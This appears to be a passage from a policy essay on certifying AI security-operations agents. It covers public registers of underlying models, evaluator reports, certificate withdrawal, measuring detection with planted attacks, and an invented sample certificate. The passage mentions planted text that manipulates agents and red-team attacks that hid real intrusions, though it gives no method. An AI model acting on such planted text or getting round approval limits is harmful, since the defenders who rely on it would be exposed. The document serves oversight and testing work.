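A shared AI model could spread one weakness across many products, as the library behind ROCA did, because planted text that manipulates the model may work against agents from a dozen vendors. A public register should list the model and version behind every certified agent so that officials can find all the affected products in minutes.

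The certification body should also publish the evaluators' report. Vendors and security staff may object that this would show attackers where to attack, so the public version could give the number of flaws found and fixed, how much effort the best attack took, and a list of what the evaluators left out, without explaining how the attack works. Buyers and regulators could read the rest in confidence. Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, which can ask for redactions in the public report, while a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board gets the complete findings.

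When the encrypted USB drives turned out to be easy to unlock, nobody revoked their certificates. A scheme for agents needs clear grounds for withdrawing a certificate and someone responsible for acting on them. Sudden withdrawal could hurt customers by removing part of their defence just as attackers learned of the weakness. Returning the agent to an advice-only role is safer, and the certification body could warn customers a few days before it tells the public.

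### Measure outcomes

NIAP never collected the figures that would show whether its evaluations helped. A scheme for agents could require vendors to report their agents' wrong actions and missed attacks from the start. But a vendor that looks hard for mistakes will report more of them, and attacks that no one notices will go unreported.

Checking a sample of closed alerts works badly when attacks are rare. Suppose ten of a company's 10,000 daily alerts come from real attacks, and the agent wrongly closes all 10,000. An analyst who reviewed 300 of them at random would have only about a one in four chance of seeing an attack, because 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ is about 0.26.

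Planted attacks are much more informative. If the agent catches 59 in a row, and the attacks are independent and resemble real ones, the customer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such attacks. The exercises take analysts' time and must look realistic to the model. A certification body that pooled results from many customers could find out whether certified agents do better than uncertified ones, and which laboratories' certificates predict good results.

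### A sample certificate

A certificate for the hypothetical company's agent might look like this. All its details and figures are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| **Product** | Release 4.1 of the agent, with one named version of its model, one set of instructions and three tools: log search, computer isolation and firewall editing |
| **Place** | The company's office network, with its present detection system, inventory and log feeds |
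| **Claim 1: approval** | The agent cannot isolate a listed server or delete an existing firewall rule without an analyst's approval, even if an attacker controls what the model writes |
| **Claim 2: limits** | Acting alone, it can isolate at most five laptops an hour and block only outside addresses. Each action ends after four hours unless an analyst confirms it |
| **Claim 3: detection** | It caught 295 of 300 planted attacks of 20 kinds. With 95% confidence, it misses no more than about 3.5% of attacks like these |
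| **Attack testing** | Three specialists spent six weeks on it, with access to the instructions and the tools' code. They could query the model but not inspect it. Their best attack took two days to prepare and hid a real attack in four of 100 attempts |
| **Taken on trust** | The model developer's account of how it trained the model, and the accuracy of the inventory between monthly scans |
| **Excluded** | Servers missing from the inventory, new kinds of attack, dishonest administrators, and analysts who approve a bad recommendation |
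| **Evaluator** | The certification body chose the laboratory and paid it from a fund to which all vendors contribute |
| **What ends it** | Any change to the model, instructions, tools or privileges; a new detection system; a cheaper attack than the best one above; a serious wrong action; or the passing of six months |
| **What suspends it** | The loss of any log feed for more than an hour, until the feed returns |
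| **After it ends or during a suspension** | The agent may investigate and recommend, but an analyst must approve every change it makes |

The first two claims depend mainly on ordinary software that limits the agent, so a laboratory could recheck them quickly after a change of model. The third depends on the model and on this company's alerts and logs. Another company with a different detection system would have to repeat the planted attacks before relying on that claim.
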